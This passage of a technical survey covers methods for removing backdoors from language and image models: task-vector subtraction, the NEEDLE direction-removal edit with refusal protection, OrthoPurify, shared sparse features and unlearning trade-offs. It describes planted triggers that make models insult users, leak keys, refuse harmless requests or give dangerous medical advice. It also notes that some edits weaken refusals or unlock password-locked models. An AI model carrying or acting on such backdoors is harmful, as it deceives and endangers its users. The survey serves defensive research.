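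Part of that evidence repeats the accuracy result, because at full strength the two vectors together give the backdoored model and the clean vector alone gives the repaired one. The clean half of the error is therefore the share of ordinary images on which the subtraction changed the prediction. The triggered half is more informative because it tests whether the trigger vector has the same effect on triggered images with and without the clean vector. Pawlak and colleagues avoid the remainder by defining a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored fine-tuned model and a separately trained clean one. Adding more of this vector to the clean model raised ASR sharply and left accuracy stable. This supports the idea of a distinct backdoor direction, but a defender who could compute the vector would already have a clean model with the skill.

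A smaller worry is that the team tuned α on validation data, so the published results reflect the best value of α rather than one set by a fixed rule. But α is a single number, and the backdoor stayed off when the team varied it slightly.

A more serious limitation is that the skill and the backdoor in these experiments have almost nothing in common. A square of noise is irrelevant to recognising a beach, and the attacker's response is always the same word. The clinic's poisoned answers probably teach some medical French along with the harmful behaviour, so subtracting a vector trained on them would weaken both. Abdelraheem and colleagues saw a related effect, in which the trade-off between ASR and accuracy worsened as they mixed more clean images into the forget set.

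Perfect weight disentanglement would not give the clinic quite what it wants either. Under the definition, the skill vector affects only inputs without the trigger. After the subtraction, the model would therefore answer a question containing the trigger as the original model θ₀ would, and θ₀ is poor at medical French. If the repair had neutralised the trigger instead, the model would use its new skill to answer.

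Neither ASR nor clean accuracy can show the difference. ASR counts only the attacker's chosen answer, so a model that labelled every triggered image "apple" instead of "orange" would score close to 0%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that after gradient ascent on text models, the trigger often stays active but leads to a different label. Its method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues do not report how often their repaired models classify triggered images correctly, which would show whether TBAR avoids this problem.

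Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, object to the whole approach. They argue that fine-tuning on a forget set does not guarantee a vector that affects only that set. Linearising the model does not provide the guarantee either. A linearised model replaces the network with its first-order approximation, so that outputs change in proportion to the weights:

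f_lin(x; θ − ατ_f) = f(x; θ) − α τ_f · ∇_θ f(x; θ)

Here τ_f is the vector from fine-tuning on the forget set. The gradient ∇_θ f(x; θ) measures how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. An output the owner wants to preserve stays the same only if its gradient is orthogonal to τ_f or zero, and the procedure does not ensure this.

The argument is correct, but it shows only that subtraction can fail. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that linearised models did better in practice. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, subtraction lowered accuracy on the target task to 10.9% in the smallest model, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same loss of accuracy on the control task. Shi and Wang's task is also harder than removing a noise patch, because they remove random training images or whole classes that resemble the images they want to keep. On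 one dataset, larger values of α reduced accuracy on the retained data so much that they set α to 0.1. The clinic's backdoor is probably between these cases and TBAR's in difficulty.

### Which backdoors overlap with the clean task

Earlier work on image classifiers helps to predict where a backdoor will fall on that scale. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that networks learn backdoors much faster than their main task. In a joint training run on CIFAR-10, ASR reached 100% within 10 passes over the data, when clean accuracy was 71%. Clean accuracy took the rest of the 100 passes to reach 94%. They therefore treat training as two stages, with the backdoor first. Let θ_b be the weights at the end of the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. A backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task if, for every triggered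 input x_b,

∇_θ f(x_b; θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = 0

To a first approximation, learning the clean task does not change the model's response to the trigger. The paper proves that such a backdoor persists through the clean stage.

Subtracting a backdoor requires that removing its update leaves clean answers unchanged. This is the reverse of what lets a backdoor survive later clean training, which is that the clean update leaves triggered answers unchanged. In the linear approximation, a training run moves the weights by a weighted sum of the gradients for its own examples, so both conditions depend on how closely the gradients for clean inputs align with those for triggered ones. A backdoor that survives clean training because these gradients barely align should also be easier to subtract once the defender knows the trigger. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that pruning and unlearning work best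 against highly orthogonal backdoors, such as those triggered by simple patches.

Their other property, linearity, means a flat boundary inside the network can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, which matters more for detection than for subtraction. In tests of 12 defences against 14 attacks, every defence failed against at least one attack, and the attacks low in orthogonality or linearity were the hardest to stop.

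An attacker can deliberately lower orthogonality. In label-specific poisoning, the trigger works only on images from one class, so the network must recognise both the class and the trigger, and the backdoor shares features with the main task. Composite attacks go further by using a combination of ordinary objects as the trigger. The clinic's backdoor may resemble label-specific poisoning, since its training data pair the harmful advice with medical questions that contain the token. If the model learned to give that advice only when a medical question contains the token, its backdoor relies on some of the same medical features as the skill.

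### Evidence from language models

Task vectors also work in language models, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that researchers have used them with the early models GPT-2 and T5. But Abdelraheem and colleagues tested TBAR only on vision models, and Pawlak and colleagues list language models as a gap in their work. Reconstructing a trigger would also be harder in text, because DECREE does it by gradually adjusting pixels, and there are no intermediate values between tokens.

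*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) writes a language model's weights as the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part. It uses this split to explain why LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, often leaves triggered behaviour in place when full fine-tuning would weaken it. Its remedy is to strengthen the clean part until it dominates, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. This suppresses the backdoor part but does not subtract it from the weights.

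Subtraction is simpler for backdoors that appear only after quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the change in weights caused by rounding as a task vector and counteracts it. Anyone with the unrounded model can compute that change directly, whereas the clinic's defender has to estimate hers from triggered examples.

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* gives the clearest warning that editing out a backdoor can damage a language model's other behaviour. It used a related edit, which removed from the weights the direction in the activations that marks the trigger. This also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, because the direction overlapped with the ones they use to refuse.

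## Removing a backdoor direction from a model's activations

The edit that weakened those refusals removes a direction from the model's activations. A defender who knows the trigger can run the same prompts with and without it, measure how the activations shift, and change the weights so the model can no longer produce that shift. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, combines this edit with protection for refusals.

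### Estimating a direction and removing it

A language model keeps a running total of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. One addition comes from attention, which gathers information from other tokens. The other comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. If h_ℓ is the total after layer ℓ, then

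h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

Here z_attn and z_mlp are activations inside the layer, and the weight matrices W_attn and W_mlp write the results to the stream. To estimate the backdoor direction at a layer, the defender takes these steps:

1. Collect 100 ordinary prompts and make a triggered copy of each.
2. Let the backdoored model answer all 200, and record the residual stream while it does so.
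3. Average over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, which gives a mean μ_t for triggered prompts and μ_o for ordinary ones.
4. Take the difference δ = μ_t − μ_o, subtract the part of it that points along μ_o, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction b.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of answers share. For the clinic's model, both groups would be medical answers in French, so b should mostly reflect the odd token and the harm.

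Kim and colleagues removed the backdoor more effectively when they averaged activations over whole answers than when they used only the last token of the prompt. With the last token, removing the direction left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100% on one model and 9% on another. With whole answers, the ASR fell to 5.5% and 2.5%. They also identified the words that b makes more likely. These included "stupid" and "idiot" for a backdoor that insults the user, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for one that leaks a key. Fragments of the trigger also appeared, so b seems to combine the trigger with the response.

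The simplest way to remove b is to edit every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The term bᵀW is what the matrix writes along b. Since b has length 1, bᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrix's output is always orthogonal to b. The change is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that an edit of this kind almost always removed the backdoor from image models.

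### Protecting refusals

On a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, this simple edit cut ASR from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose by 14.0 percentage points. On a Qwen model, that share rose by 12.8 points.

Kim and colleagues therefore also measure the refusal directions. They pair 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers that complied, and take the mean difference in activations as the main refusal direction. Three more directions capture how the differences for individual pairs vary around that mean. The four directions form the columns of a matrix R, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others.

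To check that these directions affect refusals, the team removed them from the activations of one layer of the Gemma model. On requests that the model had mostly refused, refusals fell from 95% to 48% without the main direction and to 18% without all four. Changes of the same size in random directions left refusals at 56% or more. Cosine similarity is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. For the insult backdoors on Gemma, it averaged 0.11 between b and the main refusal direction but was 0.40 between b and the four-dimensional subspace, so protecting only the main direction would have missed most of the overlap.

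NEEDLE splits b into a part inside the refusal subspace, RRᵀb, and a part outside it:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

It then makes this edit:

W⁽¹⁾ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The edit changes the matrix's output only along u. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², this removes the output's component along b, and since Rᵀu = 0, it leaves the components along the refusal directions unchanged.

### The edit in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and b = (0.6, 0.8). The part of b inside the refusal subspace is (0.6, 0), so u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. Let a layer write (1, 0.5) to the residual stream. Its component along b is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The two edits give

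simple edit: (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3)

protected edit: (1, 0.5) − (0, 0.8)/0.64 = (1, −0.75)

Both results are orthogonal to b. The simple edit cuts the refusal coordinate from 1 to 0.4, while the protected edit leaves it at 1. But the protected edit moves the output further, by 1.25 instead of 1.

In general, the protected edit moves the output 1/‖u‖ times as far as the simple one, where ‖u‖ = √(1 − c²) and c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace.

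| Similarity c | ‖u‖ | Size of the change, compared with the simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | No such edit exists |

In the last row, b lies entirely inside the refusal subspace. If b = (1, 0), for example, the edited matrix would have to write nothing along (1, 0) and also write what the original matrix wrote there. This is possible only if the original wrote nothing in that direction.

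All the extra movement is in directions outside R, which carry everything the defender did not list for protection. In the clinic's model, that would include medical French.

### Correcting one layer at a time

For a given input, the edit preserves each matrix's output along the refusal directions. But editing earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones, so the refusal part of the activations drifts. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift after each one.

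At each token i in a set of sample answers, the defender compares the original activations h_i with those of the partly edited model, h̄_i:

d_i = Rᵀ(h_i − h̄_i)

These four numbers are the missing refusal components. NEEDLE restores them with a further change to the MLP matrix, ΔW = VC, where

V = R − u(bᵀR)/‖u‖²

The columns of V are orthogonal to b, so the correction can't bring the backdoor direction back. In the two-dimensional example, V is (1, −0.75), which adds one unit of refusal and nothing along b. The matrix C decides how much correction each input needs. NEEDLE fits it by ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small:

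minimise Σ ‖C z_i − d_i‖² + λ‖C‖²

where z_i is the MLP's internal activation at token i and λ sets the penalty for large coefficients.

On the Gemma insult backdoor, the full method limited the rise in harmful answers to 5.8 percentage points, compared with 14.0 for the simple edit and 11.6 for a version that protected only one refusal direction. Most of the benefit came from protecting four directions, because the rise was still only 6.7 points without the correction. That is six or seven more harmful answers than with the full method, on a test of 749 requests. Editing the early layers as well removed this backdoor completely, but increased the average loss of general ability from 0.2% to 4.1%.

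### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B from Google and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba. Kim and colleagues gave copies of each model one of six backdoors. The triggered behaviour was an insult, a refusal of harmless requests or a secret key inserted into code, and the trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the year. They compared NEEDLE with four kinds of fine-tuning:

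- **Clean fine-tuning** trains on 100 ordinary instructions and answers.
- **Overwriting** uses the same 100 examples with the trigger added to each instruction, so the model learns to ignore it.
- **CROW** penalises large changes of direction in the activations between neighbouring layers.
- **BD-VAX** plants practice backdoors in copies of the model, compares them with clean copies to find suspicious components, and fine-tunes after suppressing those.

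The table gives averages over the six backdoors, with Gemma first and Qwen second. A negative loss of ability is a gain.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | ASR | Loss of general ability | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.50%, 99.08% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67%, 5.00% | 0.5%, 0.7% | +4.0, −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25%, 65.42% | −0.8%, −2.0% | +1.4, −2.4 |
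| Overwriting | Yes | 29.42%, 29.58% | −0.7%, −1.9% | +6.0, +3.4 |
| CROW | No | 5.00%, 63.25% | 14.8%, 4.5% | +19.8, +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58%, 27.75% | −1.6%, −3.9% | +6.5, +1.4 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR on both models. Of the other methods, only overwriting had the same knowledge of the trigger, and its average is misleading because the code backdoors raise it. Overwriting left ASR at 84% to 92% on those backdoors, which respond only to coding requests. Its 100 examples were general instructions, whereas NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, so part of the gap is probably due to the choice of examples. On the other eight backdoors, overwriting reduced ASR to 1% or less and beat NEEDLE on seven.

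Overwriting weakened refusals more where the backdoor was itself a refusal. On those four models, it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. NEEDLE's favourable average on Qwen comes from a single backdoor, where the rate fell from 57% to 28%. On the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average.

The geometry may explain why the refusal backdoor was the hardest for NEEDLE. For this backdoor, the similarity between b and the refusal subspace averaged 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen. On Gemma, the trigger's signal was also 100 to 10,000 times weaker than the insult trigger's. Comparing triggered refusals with ordinary answers would mostly measure refusal, so the team instead had the model answer each prompt without the trigger, then fed it that same answer after the prompt with and without the trigger. Any remaining difference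 in the activations had to come from the trigger.

NEEDLE also worked on a larger Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, reducing ASR on the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. With NEEDLE, ASR was 5% and 2% on two models whose poisoned fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

### General ability and the co-learned skill

All the ability scores in these experiments come from standard tests of general ability, which don't measure anything new the models learned in the poisoned fine-tune. The scores are also relative to the backdoored model, so they don't measure retained gain.

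The poisoned fine-tuning may not have taught the models any skills for the defences to preserve, since the clean examples in the training sets were mostly ordinary instructions that the models could already follow. It probably made the Qwen models with insult backdoors worse. They averaged 64% on the general tests, compared with about 70% for those with other backdoors, and three of the four fine-tuning defences raised the insult models' scores.

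The amount that the repair changes ordinary answers is a better clue to whether a new skill survives. Kim and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models predict every next token with the same probabilities. The divergence averaged 0.03 and 0.11 for NEEDLE and 0.38 to 0.73 for the fine-tuning methods. They used general instructions and coding requests, but the clinic could run the same measurement on French medical questions. A value near zero on those questions would be good evidence that the skill had survived.

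A defender can protect only a subspace she already knows is important. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a few directions, and an existing classifier could separate refusals from other answers. Nobody has identified the directions for medical French, which probably involves many more than four. Each direction added to R can shorten u but never lengthen it, so protecting more abilities can make the edit larger or eventually impossible.

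Each tested backdoor also produces a fixed piece of text, whereas the clinic's produces harmful medical advice that changes with the question. A single direction per layer may not capture that behaviour. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a removed backdoor would return after further training, so NEEDLE meets the standard for neutralising a trigger but not yet the standard for removing the mechanism.

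### Finding a direction without the trigger

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* comes closer to testing a skill learned alongside the backdoor, and its method doesn't need the trigger. The paper studies models that answer questions about images. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning of an adapter, a small network that passes image features to the language model. The defender has the adapter's original weights, its backdoored weights and a few clean examples.

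The method, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes the original adapter on the clean examples for only 2 to 16 steps. It then compares the five main directions of this small weight change with the five main directions of the backdoored one, ΔW. In tests with six attacks, most directions in one set had a close match in the other, within 30 degrees. One was always more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean set. OrthoPurify treats any direction beyond 50 degrees as hijacked, collects these in a matrix D, and removes them:

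W_repaired = W_backdoored − ΔW D Dᵀ

This edit stops the weight change learned in fine-tuning from responding to input activations along D, whereas NEEDLE restricts what a matrix can output. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, and scores on image captioning and question answering stayed level or improved. The adapter was trained on these tasks during the poisoned fine-tuning, so the result is evidence about skills learned alongside the backdoor, although both models could probably already do the tasks to some extent.

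When the team kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tune, the backdoor worked poorly. It relied on directions the model had learned for the task, but the task did not rely on the backdoor's directions. This is encouraging for separation, because a defender can remove the backdoor's directions and keep the task skill. However, a short clean fine-tune may not reveal everything the model would learn from a full one. If the model learned part of the clinic's skill only late in training, or from a few rare examples, the direction for that part could be mistaken for a hijacked one.

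For image classifiers, a defender can also estimate the shift in activations from clean pictures alone. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) compute, for each class, the smallest shift in the last layer before classification that would push every clean picture into that class. The attacker's class stands out because it needs an unusually small shift. They then fine-tune the network to give the right answer despite that shift. The search works because a classifier, unlike a language model, has only a short list of possible outputs.

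### Features that different backdoors share

A single direction may mix several signals. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Antoun and colleagues used, break activations down more finely, into simpler features that each have their own direction. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used them in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* to compare clean and backdoored versions of the model Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts.

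They listed the ten features that changed most in each of three backdoored models. They then took the five features that appeared on more than one list and tested them on four backdoors they had not used in the search. The table shows how much ASR fell when they suppressed either of the two most effective features.

| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
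| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text, planted by direct weight editing | 5% | 42% |

The unsafe advice is the closest match to the clinic's backdoor. In one example, the model tells a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product to give the child vinegar. A feature found in unrelated backdoors suppressed most of this behaviour, which suggests that a defender might not need to study the backdoor in her own model first. Similarly, Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others.

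But neither feature worked on every backdoor, and a defender without the trigger couldn't tell which one to suppress. Sparse features transferred better than a plain mean difference. A mean-difference direction estimated from one backdoor cut the attack success rate by 77% on the refusal backdoor and 39% on the unsafe-advice backdoor, but by 2% or less on the two sentiment backdoors.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features act as a general switch between modes of behaviour. Amplifying four of the five also unlocked a password-locked model on at least 83% of prompts without the password. If they are right, suppressing the features could stop the trigger from producing the backdoor response without affecting the skill. It could also disrupt conditional behaviour that the owner wants, such as answering in French when the user writes in French, but the experiments don't test this.

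After blocking the shared features during fine-tuning, they tested the models' other abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. Average scores hardly changed or rose slightly. However, two of the five models scored about 25% with or without the blocking, the same as guessing among four options, so the exam could not have detected damage in them.

A different type of backdoor did not depend on the shared features. The team trained a model on prompts that paired the year 2027 with Israeli topics, and it began to favour Israel in unrelated answers about 2027. The only two features that controlled this behaviour were specialised for Hebrew text and content about Israel. Suppressing them would presumably impair the model's answers to ordinary questions on those subjects.

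### A trigger that borrows the model's French

A Latin trigger makes the Gaperon models switch from English to French or German, and this backdoor uses some of the same attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) as ordinary text in those languages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the heads that matter most when the trigger causes a switch with those that matter most for ordinary text in the same language. Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

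Disabling the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model made it worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, so removing the German backdoor this way would also damage the model's German. Disabling the shared heads for French had no significant effect on the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that they had other ways to produce it.

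The middle layers look more promising, because the French trigger's signal seems to travel through them separately from ordinary French before the two merge in the last layer. The evidence for this separation is incomplete, since Kulumba and colleagues could not find a stable direction for ordinary French in many of those layers. They found that the trigger's signal passes through only one token position. Corrupting the activations there stopped the switch but could also produce nonsense, and they did not measure the damage to the model's French.

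The interventions by Antoun and colleagues are consistent with this. The team chose features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary requests for translation. Switching these features off at layer 15 of 32 produced the large drop in French continuations, whereas the largest drop at layer 26 was only 6 points. Amplifying a single feature at layer 15 made the model continue up to 95% of English prompts in French without the trigger. The scores for switching features off count only triggered prompts, so they don't show whether the model keeps its ordinary ability in French.

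NEEDLE's usual method would probably misestimate b for this backdoor. The triggered answers are in French and the ordinary ones in English, so the estimate would mostly capture the difference between the two languages, and removing it could leave the model unable to use French. The method used for the refusal backdoors would avoid this, because the model would process the same English answer after both versions of the prompt. The clinic's case is easier in this respect, since its model answers in French with or without the odd token.

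## Why removal damages other abilities

The Gaperon models' French trigger is hard to remove without damaging other abilities because it uses some of the same parts of the network as ordinary French. Researchers call this sharing "entanglement" and the loss of wanted abilities during a repair "collateral damage". Most of the evidence linking the two comes from experiments that remove a topic, such as biology, so it does not apply directly to backdoors.

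### Entanglement in representations and in parameters

Two domains are entangled in a model's representations when their examples produce similar activations. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an early measure for image classifiers. Let S be the forget set and R the retain set, which contains the examples the model should still handle well. Let φ_i be the activations for example i just before the last layer, μ_S and μ_R the averages for the two sets, and μ the average over all the data. The entanglement score is

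[mean of (φ_i − μ_R)² over R + mean of (φ_j − μ_S)² over S] / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²]

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the denominator measures how far apart the two averages are. If two sets of equal size each have a variance of 1, the score is 2/25 = 0.08 when their averages are 10 apart and 2/0.25 = 8 when they are 1 apart.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. Every unlearning method they tested did worse on the highly entangled sets. Methods that teach the model a wrong label for each forgotten image did especially badly, probably because the wrong label spreads to retained images with similar activations. However, the sets also differed in how typical their images were, because the researchers built them by ranking images on their distance from the average.

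Entanglement in parameters means that the same weights affect both domains. Suppose a defender takes a small step of gradient ascent on the forget set, which changes the weights by η∇L_S. To a first approximation, the loss on the retain set changes by

ΔL_R ≈ η ∇L_S · ∇L_R

Removal leaves the retained behaviour intact if the two directions are orthogonal and damages it if they are similar, as with subtracting a task vector. The two kinds of entanglement often occur together, but one can occur without the other, since one weight matrix can process two topics whose activations lie in different directions.

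### How to read a trade-off curve

Any unlearning method can avoid damage by removing almost nothing, so a single result is hard to judge. Researchers therefore run a method with several settings and plot the amount forgotten against the damage for each one. They discard any point if another shows both more forgetting and less damage. The remaining points form a curve called a Pareto frontier.

Suppose the clinic tries four strengths of the same repair:

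| Strength | ASR after repair | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 98% |
| Medium | 10% | 90% |
| Strong | 2% | 70% |
| Very strong | 3% | 50% |

The clinic can rule out the very strong repair, because the strong one is better in both columns. The choice among the other three depends on how much skill the clinic would give up for a lower attack success rate (ASR). To compare two methods or two models, we measure the damage at the same level of removal. For example, a method that kept 85% of the gain at an ASR of 2% would be better than this one at that level.

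The clinic can plot this curve only if it knows the trigger, and the curve covers only the model's behaviour immediately after the repair. Experiments in 2026 suggest that when backdoored models are retrained on another model's outputs, some of the ability they lose is suppressed rather than erased.

### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Comparing different forget sets cannot show that entanglement itself causes the damage. A direct test needs models that learned the same data with different degrees of entanglement, which gradient routing can produce. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique as a way to confine an ability to a chosen part of a network, so that deleting that part would delete the ability.

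In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, which lets the update reach some parts of the network and blocks it from others. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the topic they want to remove. They then treat three groups of examples differently:

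| Examples | Which weights compute the prediction | Which weights the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | All | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as other topics | All except the reserved weights, which are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The examples labelled as other topics teach the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

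The unlabelled group matters because no classifier finds every passage about biology. Cloud and colleagues found that the reserved part of the network learns much of the biology in the missed passages, an effect they call absorption. They explain that the labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part, which then help the model predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the model's errors, leaving less for the other weights to learn. In one experiment, they routed only the token for "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, but the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

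Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked when they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

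Cloud and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover it, the same as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. Their method also made the model slightly worse on other topics, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 5% less compute. They acknowledge that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing can improve the trade-off.

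### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used selective gradient masking to vary entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, applying masking only during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They kept the masked steps in one block because absorption would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages if those steps had been scattered through training.

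The team reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units per layer for biology. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they did not delete these after training, so all six models kept their biology knowledge. The experiment then tested how cleanly other methods could remove it.

They divided the articles into biology (3.7% of the text), adjacent topics (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) and everything else, which served as the retain set. To check the separation, they compared the models' final-layer activations for articles from different groups, using a variance-based score from Zhao and colleagues and two statistical distances. On all three measures, biology moved away from the other groups as masking increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. The adjacent topics also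 moved away from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as much. The team suspects that this was absorption too, since articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

They then applied three unlearning methods, without telling them how each model had been trained:

- **Weighted gradient ascent (WGA)** raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set. It pushes hardest on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
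- **Weight divergence regularisation (WDR)** fine-tunes on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values.
- **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** pushes the activations for biology towards random directions and holds those for the retain set in place.

The team ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They stopped a run once the loss on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further rise would reflect general damage. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the models gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

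| Method | Damage to the retain set in the least entangled models, compared with the most entangled | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower, but the 20% model did as well as the least entangled group | No clear ordering |

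The choice of removal method affected the damage more than entanglement did. RMU's damage to the retain set was about a hundred times smaller than WDR's, so it harmed the most entangled model less than WDR harmed the least entangled. But RMU's damage may be small partly because its removal is shallow. Shilov and colleagues reversed its effect in 50 steps.

Unlearning biology damaged closely related topics more than distant ones. The unlearning methods had no examples of the related topics to protect. This is probably the most important result for the clinic, because sound medical advice in French is closely related to harmful medical advice in French. General benchmarks mostly test more distant abilities, so they are likely to understate the damage to the co-learned skill. The experiment did not measure damage to a co-learned skill or to benchmark performance, since the models learned all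 their topics in pretraining and the team measured only loss.

Wybitul and colleagues point out that the change in training may have altered more than entanglement. Localisation is the most obvious candidate, because masking is designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, and that alone might make it easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level, and the five seeds varied only the unlearning. Even so, the experiment rules out differences in data or unlearning method as the explanation, which earlier studies could not do.

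### Horses, donkeys and a lower bound on damage

Image generators show a similar pattern. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied diffusion models, which turn written prompts into pictures. A user might want to erase "horse" from such a model and keep "donkey". The team defines the overlap coefficient κ as the share of the erased concept's region in activation space that other concepts also occupy. They prove that

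γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability, across all prompts, that the erased concept still appears, γ is the average shift in the activations for other concepts, and L limits how fast the output can change as the activations change. At the same strength of erasure, doubling the overlap doubles the minimum shift.

The proof assumes that erasing a concept must change the activations of every prompt in that concept's region, including prompts about something else. It also assumes enough regularity to convert a share of the region into a share of the other concepts' prompts. An edit that could distinguish a horse from a donkey by some other signal would violate the first assumption, so the bound might not apply to it.

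The team tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion. On average, none erased more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of its neighbours. The most aggressive method, STEREO, did more damage the greater the overlap:

| Erased concept | Estimated overlap | Neighbouring concepts preserved (original model = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
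| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

Five more concepts, tested with four methods, showed the same trend much more weakly, with average preservation falling only from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The overlap estimate also depends on the step of image generation at which it is measured. For "castle", it was 0.27 at the halfway point but 0.77 at an earlier step. As with Wikipedia, the models had learned all these concepts in pretraining.

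### What a model can forget without cost

Even a heavily entangled text may contain parts that a model can forget without harming anything else. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, give a condition for finding them. Let R(θ) be the loss on the retain set and R* its lowest possible value. For each token i in the forget set, let ℓ_i(θ) be a forgetting loss, which reaches its minimum ℓ_min when the model has forgotten the token. The retain conflict of a group of tokens A is

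C(A) = min over θ of [ R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i in A} (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min) ]

The conflict is zero if a single model can forget every token in A and still reach the lowest possible retain loss. The name of a person's home town might meet this condition, but the word "the" would not, because the model also has to predict it in the retained text.

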